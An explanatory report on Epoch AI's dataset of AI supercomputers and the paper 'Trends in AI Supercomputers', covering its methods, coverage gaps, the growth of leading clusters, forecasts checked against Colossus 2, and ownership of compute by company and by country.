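# Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers and the paper "Trends in AI Supercomputers"

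## What did Epoch AI count, and how?

An AI supercomputer, also called a GPU cluster, is a large group of AI chips on one campus. AI chips are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use these clusters to train AI models and then to run them for customers. The computing capacity, or "compute," used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, mostly because the clusters have become larger and faster.

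Owners of AI supercomputers publish little about them, so Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used public reports to build a dataset of about 500 systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The paper used the dataset to measure how large the leading systems had become, what they cost, how much power they needed, who owned them and which countries hosted them. Konstantin Pilz was at Georgetown University. James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim were at Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, and Heim also worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper appeared in April 2025, and Epoch AI hosted the data.

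"Trends in AI Supercomputers" measures performance in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second. It multiplies the peak rate that a manufacturer advertises for a chip by the number of chips, which gives a theoretical maximum. For large training runs, the paper assumes that developers achieve about 40% of that maximum. The rate also depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. At lower precision, numbers are rounded more coarsely, but chips calculate much faster. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s and have since moved partly to 8-bit. The paper uses 16-bit performance for its main trends because 92% of the analyzed systems support that precision.

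Epoch AI also reports many of the figures in H100-equivalents, which are a system's performance divided by that of one H100, whose peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. The result depends on the precision used, and Epoch AI advises users to treat it as a rough indication of scale, especially for systems older than about 2021.

### Why the existing lists fell short

The Top500, a ranking published twice a year since 1993, is the usual place to look up large computers. Owners submit their own machines, and cloud companies have little reason to submit theirs, since the test ties up equipment and engineers that could be earning money. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions.

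The test is also a poor measure of AI performance. It measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations, and TOP500 rejects any method that works below full 64-bit precision and refines the answer afterward. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores, 5.6 × 10¹⁷ and 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku at 8-bit precision.

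Commercial trackers cover AI systems better, but only customers can use them. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis and the news site The Information keep databases for subscribers, and the market research firm Omdia sells figures on chip shipments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes SemiAnalysis's data center model as a business forecasting product that is closed to the public. These trackers also focus on the present, so they are little help in studying how AI systems have changed since 2019.

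### What counts as one system

Epoch AI's dataset includes a system if it contains chips suitable for training large models and, on the day it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the largest known system. For chips missing from its own hardware list, Epoch AI considered whether they supported the low precisions common in AI training, had dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, had fast memory, and had been used to train a notable model. Some cases still required judgment. China's Sunway OceanLight has more than 100,000 processors that mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs, but Epoch AI included it because the processors handle 16-bit arithmetic and the system ranked in the world's top ten.

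The 1% threshold rises because hardware improves quickly. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) later fixed it at 1,000 for all clusters that opened after 2024. A cluster of 1,500 H100s that opened in March 2025 therefore fails the paper's rule but passes the later one, so newer downloads of the dataset can include clusters that the paper's rule excludes.

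Deciding where one system ends and the next begins was harder. Pilz and colleagues considered counting the chips in a single building, but that would split clusters whose chips work together across several buildings on a site. A fixed radius of two or five miles would require exact locations, which they mostly lacked. They could also have counted any set of chips able to train a large model together, however far apart. This definition is appealing because Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained models across several campuses, but applying it requires details of network connections that owners almost never publish.

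Epoch AI counted supercomputers by campus. A company that links three sites for one training run therefore appears in the data as the owner of three smaller systems. The dataset can also include campuses where the network between the chips is too slow for efficient training. Epoch AI accepted this because a better network costs only about 10–20% of the price of the whole system, so an owner could upgrade fairly easily.

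### From web searches to 470 systems

Epoch AI relied mostly on automated searches to collect the data. It divided the period from January 2019 to March 2025 into consecutive 12-day windows, searched Google in each window for nine phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster," and kept the first 10 to 30 results. It also searched year by year for individual countries. The searches yielded over 20,000 web pages. A script sent the text of each page to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to list every cluster mentioned and the number and type of its chips.

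After removing duplicates, Epoch AI had about 2,500 candidates. It used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each, then checked them all by hand. An Epoch AI employee rechecked more than 500 of the important entries, mainly the very large systems, the outliers and most of the Chinese systems. Because people made the final decision, a mistake by GPT-4o was more likely to leave out a real system than to add a false one.

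Epoch AI used other sources to fill some of the gaps in the data. For machines in the Top500, it estimated the number of chips by dividing the listed number of accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip. It also drew on its own database of notable models, benchmark results and a GPU rental marketplace. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

Even a confirmed system can have uncertain details. Amazon, for instance, described clusters of "more than 4,000" A100 chips, and in such cases Epoch AI made an estimate and explained it in a note. Opening dates usually come from the first report that a system exists, so most are probably a few weeks to a few months late.

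"Trends in AI Supercomputers" starts from a raw dataset of 825 entries and excludes 99, of which 85 were too small and most of the rest had unsuitable chips. From the remaining 726, it removes 92 possible duplicates, 36 entries that might not be on a single campus, 15 with weak evidence and 113 that were still only planned. This leaves 470 systems for the analysis of owners and countries, 389 of them from 2019 or later. The "500 AI supercomputers" in the abstract are the 501 entries dated 2019 to 2025 before most of this filtering. The growth rates are based on just 57 systems that were among the ten most powerful in the world when they opened.

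### Estimating power and cost

Few owners disclose how much electricity their systems need, so for 85% of the dataset the authors calculated it:

Peak power = chip power × number of chips × server overhead × PUE

Chip power is the manufacturer's maximum rating. Server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, network switches and storage around the AI chips. The authors used 2.03 for every system, based on Nvidia's specifications for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of a facility's total power to the power of its computing equipment. The rest of the facility's power goes mostly to cooling and power conversion. The authors' PUE values for AI data centers fall from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025.

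The largest system in the data as of March 2025 was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Its 200,000 chips at 700 watts each come to 140 megawatts (MW). Multiplying by 2.03 gives 284 MW for all the computing equipment, and multiplying again by 1.10 gives about 312 MW for the facility, which the paper rounds to 300.

Epoch AI later lowered the overhead factor to 1.82. The same calculation then gives 280 MW, which matches the figure on the dataset's web page, *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), in July 2025. The new factor agrees with NVIDIA's datasheet, which lists a maximum draw of about 10.2 kW for a DGX H100 server, including 5.6 kW for its eight chips. But the datasheet leaves out the switches and storage that a system of thousands of servers also needs, so 280 MW may be slightly low.

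Pilz and colleagues checked their estimates against the owners' figures where both existed and found a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the formula distinguishes large systems from small ones, but much weaker evidence that its estimates aren't all too high or too low by a similar proportion. For example, replacing 2.03 with 1.82 throughout would lower every estimate by about a tenth without changing the correlation. The formula also estimates peak demand, which is usually well above average consumption.

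The cost estimates use a similar chain:

Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of the chips to the price of complete servers, and comes from three older Nvidia models. The factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers, on the assumption that it makes up 19% of the final bill. The factor of 0.85 applies a 15% discount for bulk buyers. Together, the three factors turn $1 of chips into about $1.71 of hardware. This excludes buildings, electricity and maintenance.

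The discount is probably the least certain part of the cost estimate. Buyers negotiate it in private, and US national laboratories may have received discounts of close to 50%. For Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Epoch AI lists a calculated cost of $967 million and a reported cost of $620 million, both in 2025 dollars. Chip prices are also uncertain, since they often come from retailers, and Google does not sell its TPUs. The authors expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of their estimate in 90% of cases. For Colossus, estimated at $7 billion, the range is from a little over $2 billion to about $21 billion.

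### How much the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues tested their coverage, the share of existing AI compute that the dataset includes, in four ways. In two of the tests, they compared their chip counts with outside estimates of how many chips manufacturers had produced and how many the large companies owned.

| | Outside estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By chip** | | | |
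| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 (for China) | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20 (for China) | 1 million | 0 | 0% |
| **By company** | | | |
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| CoreWeave | 250,000 | 57,000 | 23% |
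| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google (Nvidia chips only) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Tencent | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Amazon | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

Across all chip types, the dataset has 1.2 million chips out of an estimated 9.6 to 13.1 million, or 9–12.5%. Across the eight companies, it has 14–16%. The outside estimates come from press reports and analysts, and "Trends in AI Supercomputers" warns that nobody can verify the company figures. Some of the paper's percentages are slightly off. For example, 830,000 out of 2.5 to 4.5 million is 18–33%, not the paper's 20–37%.

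A zero in the table can mean that the authors knew of chips but left them out of the count. Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023, but the authors excluded them because Amazon did not make clear whether each cluster was on one campus. They also excluded 30,000 H20s that probably belong to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

For China, Epoch AI also compared the dataset with an estimate of the country's total 16-bit performance by the market research firm IDC. The dataset covered 14% of IDC's total in 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. These shares are higher than the near-absence of chips made for the Chinese market would suggest, because many Chinese entries give a performance figure without naming the chip. Those entries count in the comparison with IDC's total but not in the chip and company counts.

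The last test checked whether the dataset contained a system that could have carried out each of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. It did for 12 of them. Three of those systems had entered the dataset only because of reports about the training run itself, which makes the test partly circular, and another three were plausible but unconfirmed matches. The dataset had no matching system for OpenAI's GPT-4o or for any of the three Claude models on the list. It had a match for 16 of the 25 largest Chinese runs, but half of those matches were unconfirmed.

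"Trends in AI Supercomputers" uses these tests to estimate the dataset's overall coverage at 10–20%. This is a rounded judgment, and the first three tests support it well enough. The test based on training runs gives a higher share, most likely because companies announce their biggest systems and keep quiet about the rest. If so, the data are more complete for the largest systems, which the growth rates are based on, than for the totals by owner and country.

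Google's TPUs are nearly absent from the dataset because Google uses most of them in its own data centers and gains little by describing them. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers and like to publicize successful projects. The search method may also have contributed a little, because three of the nine search phrases named Nvidia chips and none named a TPU.

Chinese companies have stronger reasons not to disclose their supercomputers. Announcements of new systems in the late 2010s and early 2020s often led to US sanctions, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Owners of smuggled chips have even more reason to withhold information. Chinese sources often omit the type of chip or the numerical precision that a performance figure refers to, and some report several campuses together.

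### The anonymous Chinese entries

Epoch AI removed the names and source links of Chinese systems from the public dataset and rounded those systems' numerical values to one significant figure. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding these systems. They feared that owners would take the information down, and noted that Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had vanished or been replaced by malware.

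The fear had some basis. In May 2023 Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Beijing had restricted foreign access to Chinese data partly because studies by American think tanks had alarmed officials. Researchers at one of those think tanks, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote in Time that the restricted data included contracts, patents, dissertations and statistics.

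The Chinese entries are much harder to check than the European ones. A reader can check a European cluster by opening the source, confirming the number of chips and redoing the power calculation. Chinese entries give only a date and some rounded numbers, and a listed 10,000 chips could be anything from 9,500 to 15,000. Outsiders also can't tell whether two of these entries describe the same campus. In a public file of 482 records, only about 59% name the owner, the chip type or a source, and the Chinese entries probably account for most of the missing information. Epoch AI offered the full data to some trusted researchers on request. Everyone else has to rely on the comparison with IDC, which tests only the national total.

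### Renaming and deprecation

The dataset was still called "AI Supercomputers" in July 2025 but had been renamed by early September. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, explained that the old name was too narrow. Many of the clusters do work unrelated to AI, and some lack the networks that demanding AI training needs. Such clusters qualify because the inclusion rule is based on chips and their theoretical speed and never required proof that anyone had used a system for AI.

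By April 2026 Epoch AI had marked the dataset as deprecated, meaning that Epoch AI no longer recommends it for current use. In the notice, Epoch AI refers readers to a newer database of AI data centers, which relies on satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) presented that database.

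## How fast did the largest systems grow, and did the forecast hold?

Pilz and colleagues measured growth from January 2019 to March 2025 by fitting exponential curves to their 57 top-ten systems. Performance rose 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

| | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Performance per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
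| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by about 1.6× a year, which together gives roughly 2.5× a year. AI chips in general improved by only about 1.38× a year at 16-bit precision, but the owners of the largest systems tend to buy the newest chips. Nvidia's V100 provided over 90% of the performance in the dataset between 2019 and 2021. The A100 had overtaken it by 2023, and the H100 provided more than 50% by July 2024.

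Traditional supercomputers improved much more slowly. The performance of the fastest machine in the Top500 at 64-bit precision grew about 1.45× a year between 1994 and 2023. Governments paid for many of those machines, and their budgets rose slowly.

AI supercomputers grew fast enough to account for the rise in training compute. The performance of the leading company-owned systems, measured at whichever precision was fastest, grew about 3.0× a year, and the largest training runs also grew 1.4× longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2×, which matches the annual growth in compute for the largest runs.

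### Power and efficiency

The leading systems' computing performance grew 2.5× a year, while their performance per watt improved by 1.34× a year, so a fixed amount of computing needed about 25% less power each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.34 gives power growth of about 1.9× a year, close to the 2.0× that Pilz and colleagues found when they fitted power directly.

Newer chips use less energy per operation, but each one draws more power. If the number of chips grows 1.6× a year and power grows 2.0×, power per chip rises by about a quarter a year. Nearly all of the efficiency gain came from the chips. Cooling and power conversion already took only a small share of AI data centers' power, so improving them could add little.

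### From Summit to Colossus

At the start of 2019 the fastest system was Summit, a US government machine for scientific research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus.

| | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.98 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 57× |
| AI chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 7× |
| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |
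| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× |

A footnote in "Trends in AI Supercomputers" lists Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This is almost certainly an error, because it would make Colossus less than six times as fast as Summit, while the authors report a gain of over 50 times.

The increases in the table are smaller than the growth rates would produce. At 2.5× a year, performance would have risen almost 300-fold in just over six years, but the record rose 57-fold, or about 1.9× a year. The regression leaves out Summit because it opened before 2019. Pilz and colleagues found that several large systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the fitted trend, but they could not tell whether those systems were the largest until 2021 or whether the dataset was missing others.

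The 2.5× figure therefore describes new entrants to the top ten better than it describes the record, which rose in jumps. The record rose only sevenfold between June 2019 and June 2024, then eightfold in the next nine months as Colossus overtook a Meta cluster of about 25,000 H100s.

### The forecast for 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and multiplied its figures by the growth rates for each year up to June 2030. By then, the leading system would have:

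- performance of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, equal to 20 million H100s
- 2 million chips, each about ten times as fast as an H100
- hardware worth $200 billion, in a data center costing another $90 billion or so
- a power requirement of 9 gigawatts (GW)

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" calls this method "simplistic." The method assumes that growth rates stay the same for five years, and it starts from a system that had just far exceeded the previous record. Small differences in the rates also compound, so the 90% interval for power growth, 1.6× to 2.2× a year, gives anything from 3.5 to 19 GW in June 2030. The published figures appear to include only five years of growth, although June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025, so they are slightly low even under the paper's assumptions.

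Other power forecasts are lower. An earlier Epoch AI study extrapolated to 6 GW. According to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, expect training a leading model could need more than 4 GW by 2030.

Pilz and colleagues argued that power would limit growth before chips or money did. If AI chip production grew 1.3× to 2× a year, it would reach 7 to 144 million chips in 2030, and a system with 2 million chips would use 1% to 27% of them. Money also looked available. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Amazon more than $100 billion, while plans for OpenAI's Stargate project called for up to $500 billion over four years.

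Power would be harder to supply, because nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and no known industrial site used even several gigawatts. The authors thought a 2 GW system in 2028 was feasible but expected a 9 GW site to face problems with permits, equipment supply and perhaps local opposition. Companies would then have to split training runs across several sites, as a few already had. This could give a single run the same total performance without any one system reaching 9 GW.

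### Colossus 2 in 2026

The paper's trends imply that the leading system would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents and 1 GW by the end of November 2026, 21 months after the starting point. On November 30, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, which is also in Memphis and belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW.

The paper's 300 MW figure for Colossus covers the whole facility, while the 1,246 MW figure for Colossus 2 covers only IT power, which is the power for computing equipment. Epoch AI puts facility power 20–50% higher than IT power across the sites it covers, so Colossus 2 would need roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW in total.

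Comparing that range with the paper's 1 GW would overstate the growth, because Epoch AI now allows more for cooling and power conversion than the paper did. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a fairer baseline of 278 MW of IT power at the original site in February 2025. If that doubled every year from March 2025, it would reach about 940 MW by the end of November 2026.

| | Colossus, early 2025 | Trend, end of November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 27 | Colossus 2, November 30 |
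|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 |
| IT power | 278 MW | about 940 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |

The precision also differs, since the paper's forecast uses 16-bit performance and the newer estimates use 8-bit. This makes little difference here because Nvidia's H100 and the newer Blackwell chips in Colossus 2 all run about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the ratio between their speeds is about the same at either precision.

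The comparison depends much more on the date. Colossus 2 opened in stages, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images, estimates of cooling capacity and company filings to date them. The site had 278,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, 556,000 in April 2026 and 1.112 million in June 2026. The trend for mid-June was about 650,000, so the site was then about 70% above it. On November 27, Epoch AI still listed the June figures, and the site was only slightly above the trend. Three days later, the lead was back to almost 50%.

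The latest power estimate is about a third above the trend, which is within the usual error. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80% of its IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI expects its compute estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3, so the lead in compute is somewhat more certain. SpaceX also disclosed chip counts for the earlier stages, so those figures are more reliable than estimates based only on cooling equipment.

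The efficiency trend held up well. Colossus 2 has about 65% more compute per megawatt of IT power than Colossus had in early 2025, close to the 67% that growth of 1.34× a year would give. The cost trend is harder to test because Epoch AI now estimates capital cost by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. At the $26 billion rate, the hardware for Colossus 2 cost about $32 billion, against a trend value of about $22 billion, but most of the difference comes from the higher power estimate.

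Colossus 2 was ahead of the long-run trend but behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026. It did not reach 1 GW until around June, and it reached 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the last days of November.

Colossus 2 also may not be one system in the same sense as Colossus. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described the original Colossus as the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster," leaving aside Google's training across sites. Three companies (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor) use Colossus 2, and Epoch AI cautions that a single data center might not operate as one training cluster. A single training run may therefore be unable to use all of Colossus 2's capacity.

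### The single-site records

Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. The record passed from Colossus to Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, then to Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, and later alternated between New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3× a year. These rates imply that compute per watt improved by about 1.4× a year, slightly faster than "Trends in AI Supercomputers" found.

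These rates are higher than the paper's 2.5× and 2.0×, but they cover a different period and sample. The paper's fit used 57 systems over six years, while the compute record has ten observations in less than two. Epoch AI began the series with the launch of Colossus because the investment boom started to deliver finished data centers then, so the series excludes the slower years before 2024. When Epoch AI varied the sizes and dates at random to reflect their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. That range includes the paper's 2.5×, so growth in the record may have sped up, but ten observations are too few to be sure.

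Growth will probably be slower over the next year. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and it projects Colossus 2 at 1.82 million H100-equivalents from February. If Colossus 2 stays at that size, the paper's trend will catch up with it in about August 2027. Epoch AI expected two much larger sites, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, to restore the faster trend by early 2028. But on October 30 it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

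### What this means for 2030

The leading site is ahead of the trend, so it could grow more slowly from here and still reach the 2030 figures. From the November 2026 level, compute would have to grow about 2.1× a year and power 1.6× to 1.7×. Plans for 2028 are consistent with those rates. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW of IT power. That is about 2.7 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's usual ratio for large cloud companies, compared with the paper's forecast of 2 GW for June 2028.

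That site, or another, would still have to more than triple in the following two years to reach 9 GW. Epoch AI includes planned sites only once construction has started, which limits most of its projections to two or three years ahead. The 2026 data therefore support the paper's forecast up to about 2028 but give little direct evidence about 2030.

Chip supply could limit growth more than *Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicted. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. If the largest site's computing power keeps growing 3.3× a year, it will take a growing share of the world's new chips. Evidence on whether money will limit growth is mixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their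 operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August it studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Power is scarce, but so far companies have found ways around the limits of the grid. The energy data company Cleanview reported that Colossus 2 had no utility power in 2026. Instead, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, which Epoch AI suggests may have been to get faster approval. Others build in places such as Texas, where power is easier to obtain because of abundant natural gas and lighter regulation, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The International Energy Agency found that power supply was barely keeping up with AI data centers, as Morales (2026) reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The projected combined capacity of 93 large sites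 was around 50 GW, an average of just over 0.5 GW each.

The predicted shift to training across several sites has been slower. In June 2026, Epoch AI said that clusters linking several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only at smaller scales than the largest systems.

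## Who owns the compute, and how much is in the United States and China?

Between 2019 and 2025 the lead in AI supercomputing passed from government machines such as Summit to company-owned ones such as Colossus. Pilz and colleagues measured this shift by classifying the systems in their dataset as private, public or mixed. A system is private if a company owns it, and public if a government body or university does. It is mixed if its owners come from both sectors, or if a government provided more than 25% of the funding for a private project.

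The private share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. Mixed systems made up the rest. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7× a year (90% interval 2.5–2.9×), compared with 1.9× (1.6–2.2×) for the leading public systems, which started out larger. By March 2025, the largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus.

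"Trends in AI Supercomputers" gives a commercial explanation for the shift from government to company ownership. Governments built machines like Summit for research across many sciences. In the early 2020s, companies began to train models they could sell, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. The results attracted investment, which paid for larger systems and better models. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government systems, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimate for Colossus. Governments also tend to build only a few systems, while a large technology company may build dozens because it has to run models for its customers as well as train them.

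Pilz and colleagues think their data may understate the shift toward private ownership, since companies disclose less than governments do. This is a good reason to think the dataset's private share is too low, but it doesn't show that the rise in that share is too small. If the dataset's coverage of company compute was only a quarter of its coverage of public compute in both 2019 and 2025, the true private share, excluding mixed systems, would have risen from about 73% to 96%. That is a rise of 23 percentage points, compared with about 44 in the dataset. The dataset would understate the rise only if companies had become much more secretive over the period. In either case, companies now own the large majority of the compute.

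### Shares by country

The United States hosted about 70% of the computing performance in the dataset at the start of 2019, and China about 20%. China's share reached about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell. In March 2025 the United States had about 75%, China 15% and the European Union roughly 5%.

Pilz and colleagues trace the American lead to the country's earlier strength in cloud computing and AI development. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the world cloud market in 2019, and American companies helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's records. Once companies replaced governments as the main buyers of AI supercomputers, countries known for public supercomputing, such as Japan, Germany and the UK, fell behind.

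China's share fell after the American export controls of October 2022, but "Trends in AI Supercomputers" could not determine whether the 2022 peak was real, so the controls may not explain the fall. The dataset captures so little of the total that one large system can noticeably change a country's share. The largest system in the data in June 2021 was China's Sunway OceanLight, itself a borderline case for inclusion.

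Even if the peak was real, China's share could have fallen simply because American companies were buying so much compute. Colossus alone had slightly more 16-bit performance than all the Chinese systems in the dataset combined. The export controls probably contributed, since Chinese companies could not legally buy the H100s used in the new American systems. But the dataset can't be used to separate the effect of the controls from that of the American investment boom.

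Growing Chinese secrecy is a less likely explanation for the low share in 2025. The dataset's coverage of China, measured against IDC's national total, was higher in 2024 than in 2020 or 2023.

### How large was the American lead?

The answer depends on the measure:

| March 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 to 1 |
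| H100-equivalents | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 to 1 |

"Trends in AI Supercomputers" says the American total is "almost 9 times larger" than China's. Neither row gives that ratio, and even allowing for rounding, the H100-equivalents give a ratio of at most 8.1.

The ratios differ because the H100-equivalents in this comparison use each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8-bit, divided by the H100's 8-bit speed. The H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so a system with no faster 8-bit mode counts as half as many H100s as it would at 16-bit. China's systems equal about 190,000 H100s at 16-bit but only 110,000 on this measure, so most of the Chinese performance in the data must come from systems with no recorded 8-bit speedup. Some of their chips probably lack a faster 8-bit mode, and some entries may be missing an 8-bit figure.

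Uneven coverage could matter even more. The paper's coverage estimate of 10–20% is for the dataset as a whole, not for each country. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what would happen if the two countries were at opposite ends of that range:

| Coverage of the US | Coverage of China | True ratio, 16-bit | True ratio, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.4 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |
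| Equal | Equal | 4.8 to 1 | 7.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 9.6 to 1 | 15.5 to 1 |

The United States is ahead in every case, but the size of its lead varies fourfold on either measure. The coverage tests give some evidence for the bottom row. The dataset captured a larger share of IDC's Chinese total in 2024 than of AI chips worldwide, and it captured very few of Google's TPUs, so it probably missed a larger share of the American total than of the Chinese one.

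### Counting chips from sales

In 2026 Epoch AI began to estimate ownership from chip makers' financial accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on owners to announce their clusters. It uses mostly revenue and average prices to estimate how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have supplied, then divides those chips among their owners (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

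Some chips are easy to assign to owners. Google owned all its TPUs through 2025, and Amazon owned its Trainium chips. Epoch AI assigns all Huawei chips to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of large sales outside China.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners because the company has many customers and rarely names them. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI divides this revenue among customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. These companies pay an estimated 5–10% less per chip than other buyers, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3–6%.

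Other owners disclose enough for Epoch AI to estimate their compute separately. For example, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported 850 MW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure and the typical power use of each chip to estimate that CoreWeave was operating about 780,000 H100-equivalents. At market rental prices, its chips would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

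Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, and reports the median. The result still depends heavily on analysts' estimates, especially for the split between Amazon and Google. Chips can also take weeks or months to start running in a data center after their sale is recorded.

By this method, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to 5 million H100s. TPUs made up almost 4 million of those and were almost absent from the older dataset.

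The 71% covers only five companies, so the overall private share could be well above the paper's 80%. CoreWeave, xAI and dozens of smaller cloud companies own much of the rest. Nvidia attributed 15% of its 2025 data center revenue to "sovereign AI," meaning projects to give countries outside the United States their own AI capacity. Governments usually promote these projects, but companies own them. Under the paper's rules, such a project is private unless a government pays for more than a quarter of it.

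Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The paper's figure is 15%, but much of the difference comes from how compute is measured. In H100-equivalents, China's share in the paper's data is below 11%. The sales data also include the TPUs and cover nine more months of American purchases.

Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips.

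### Smuggled and rented chips

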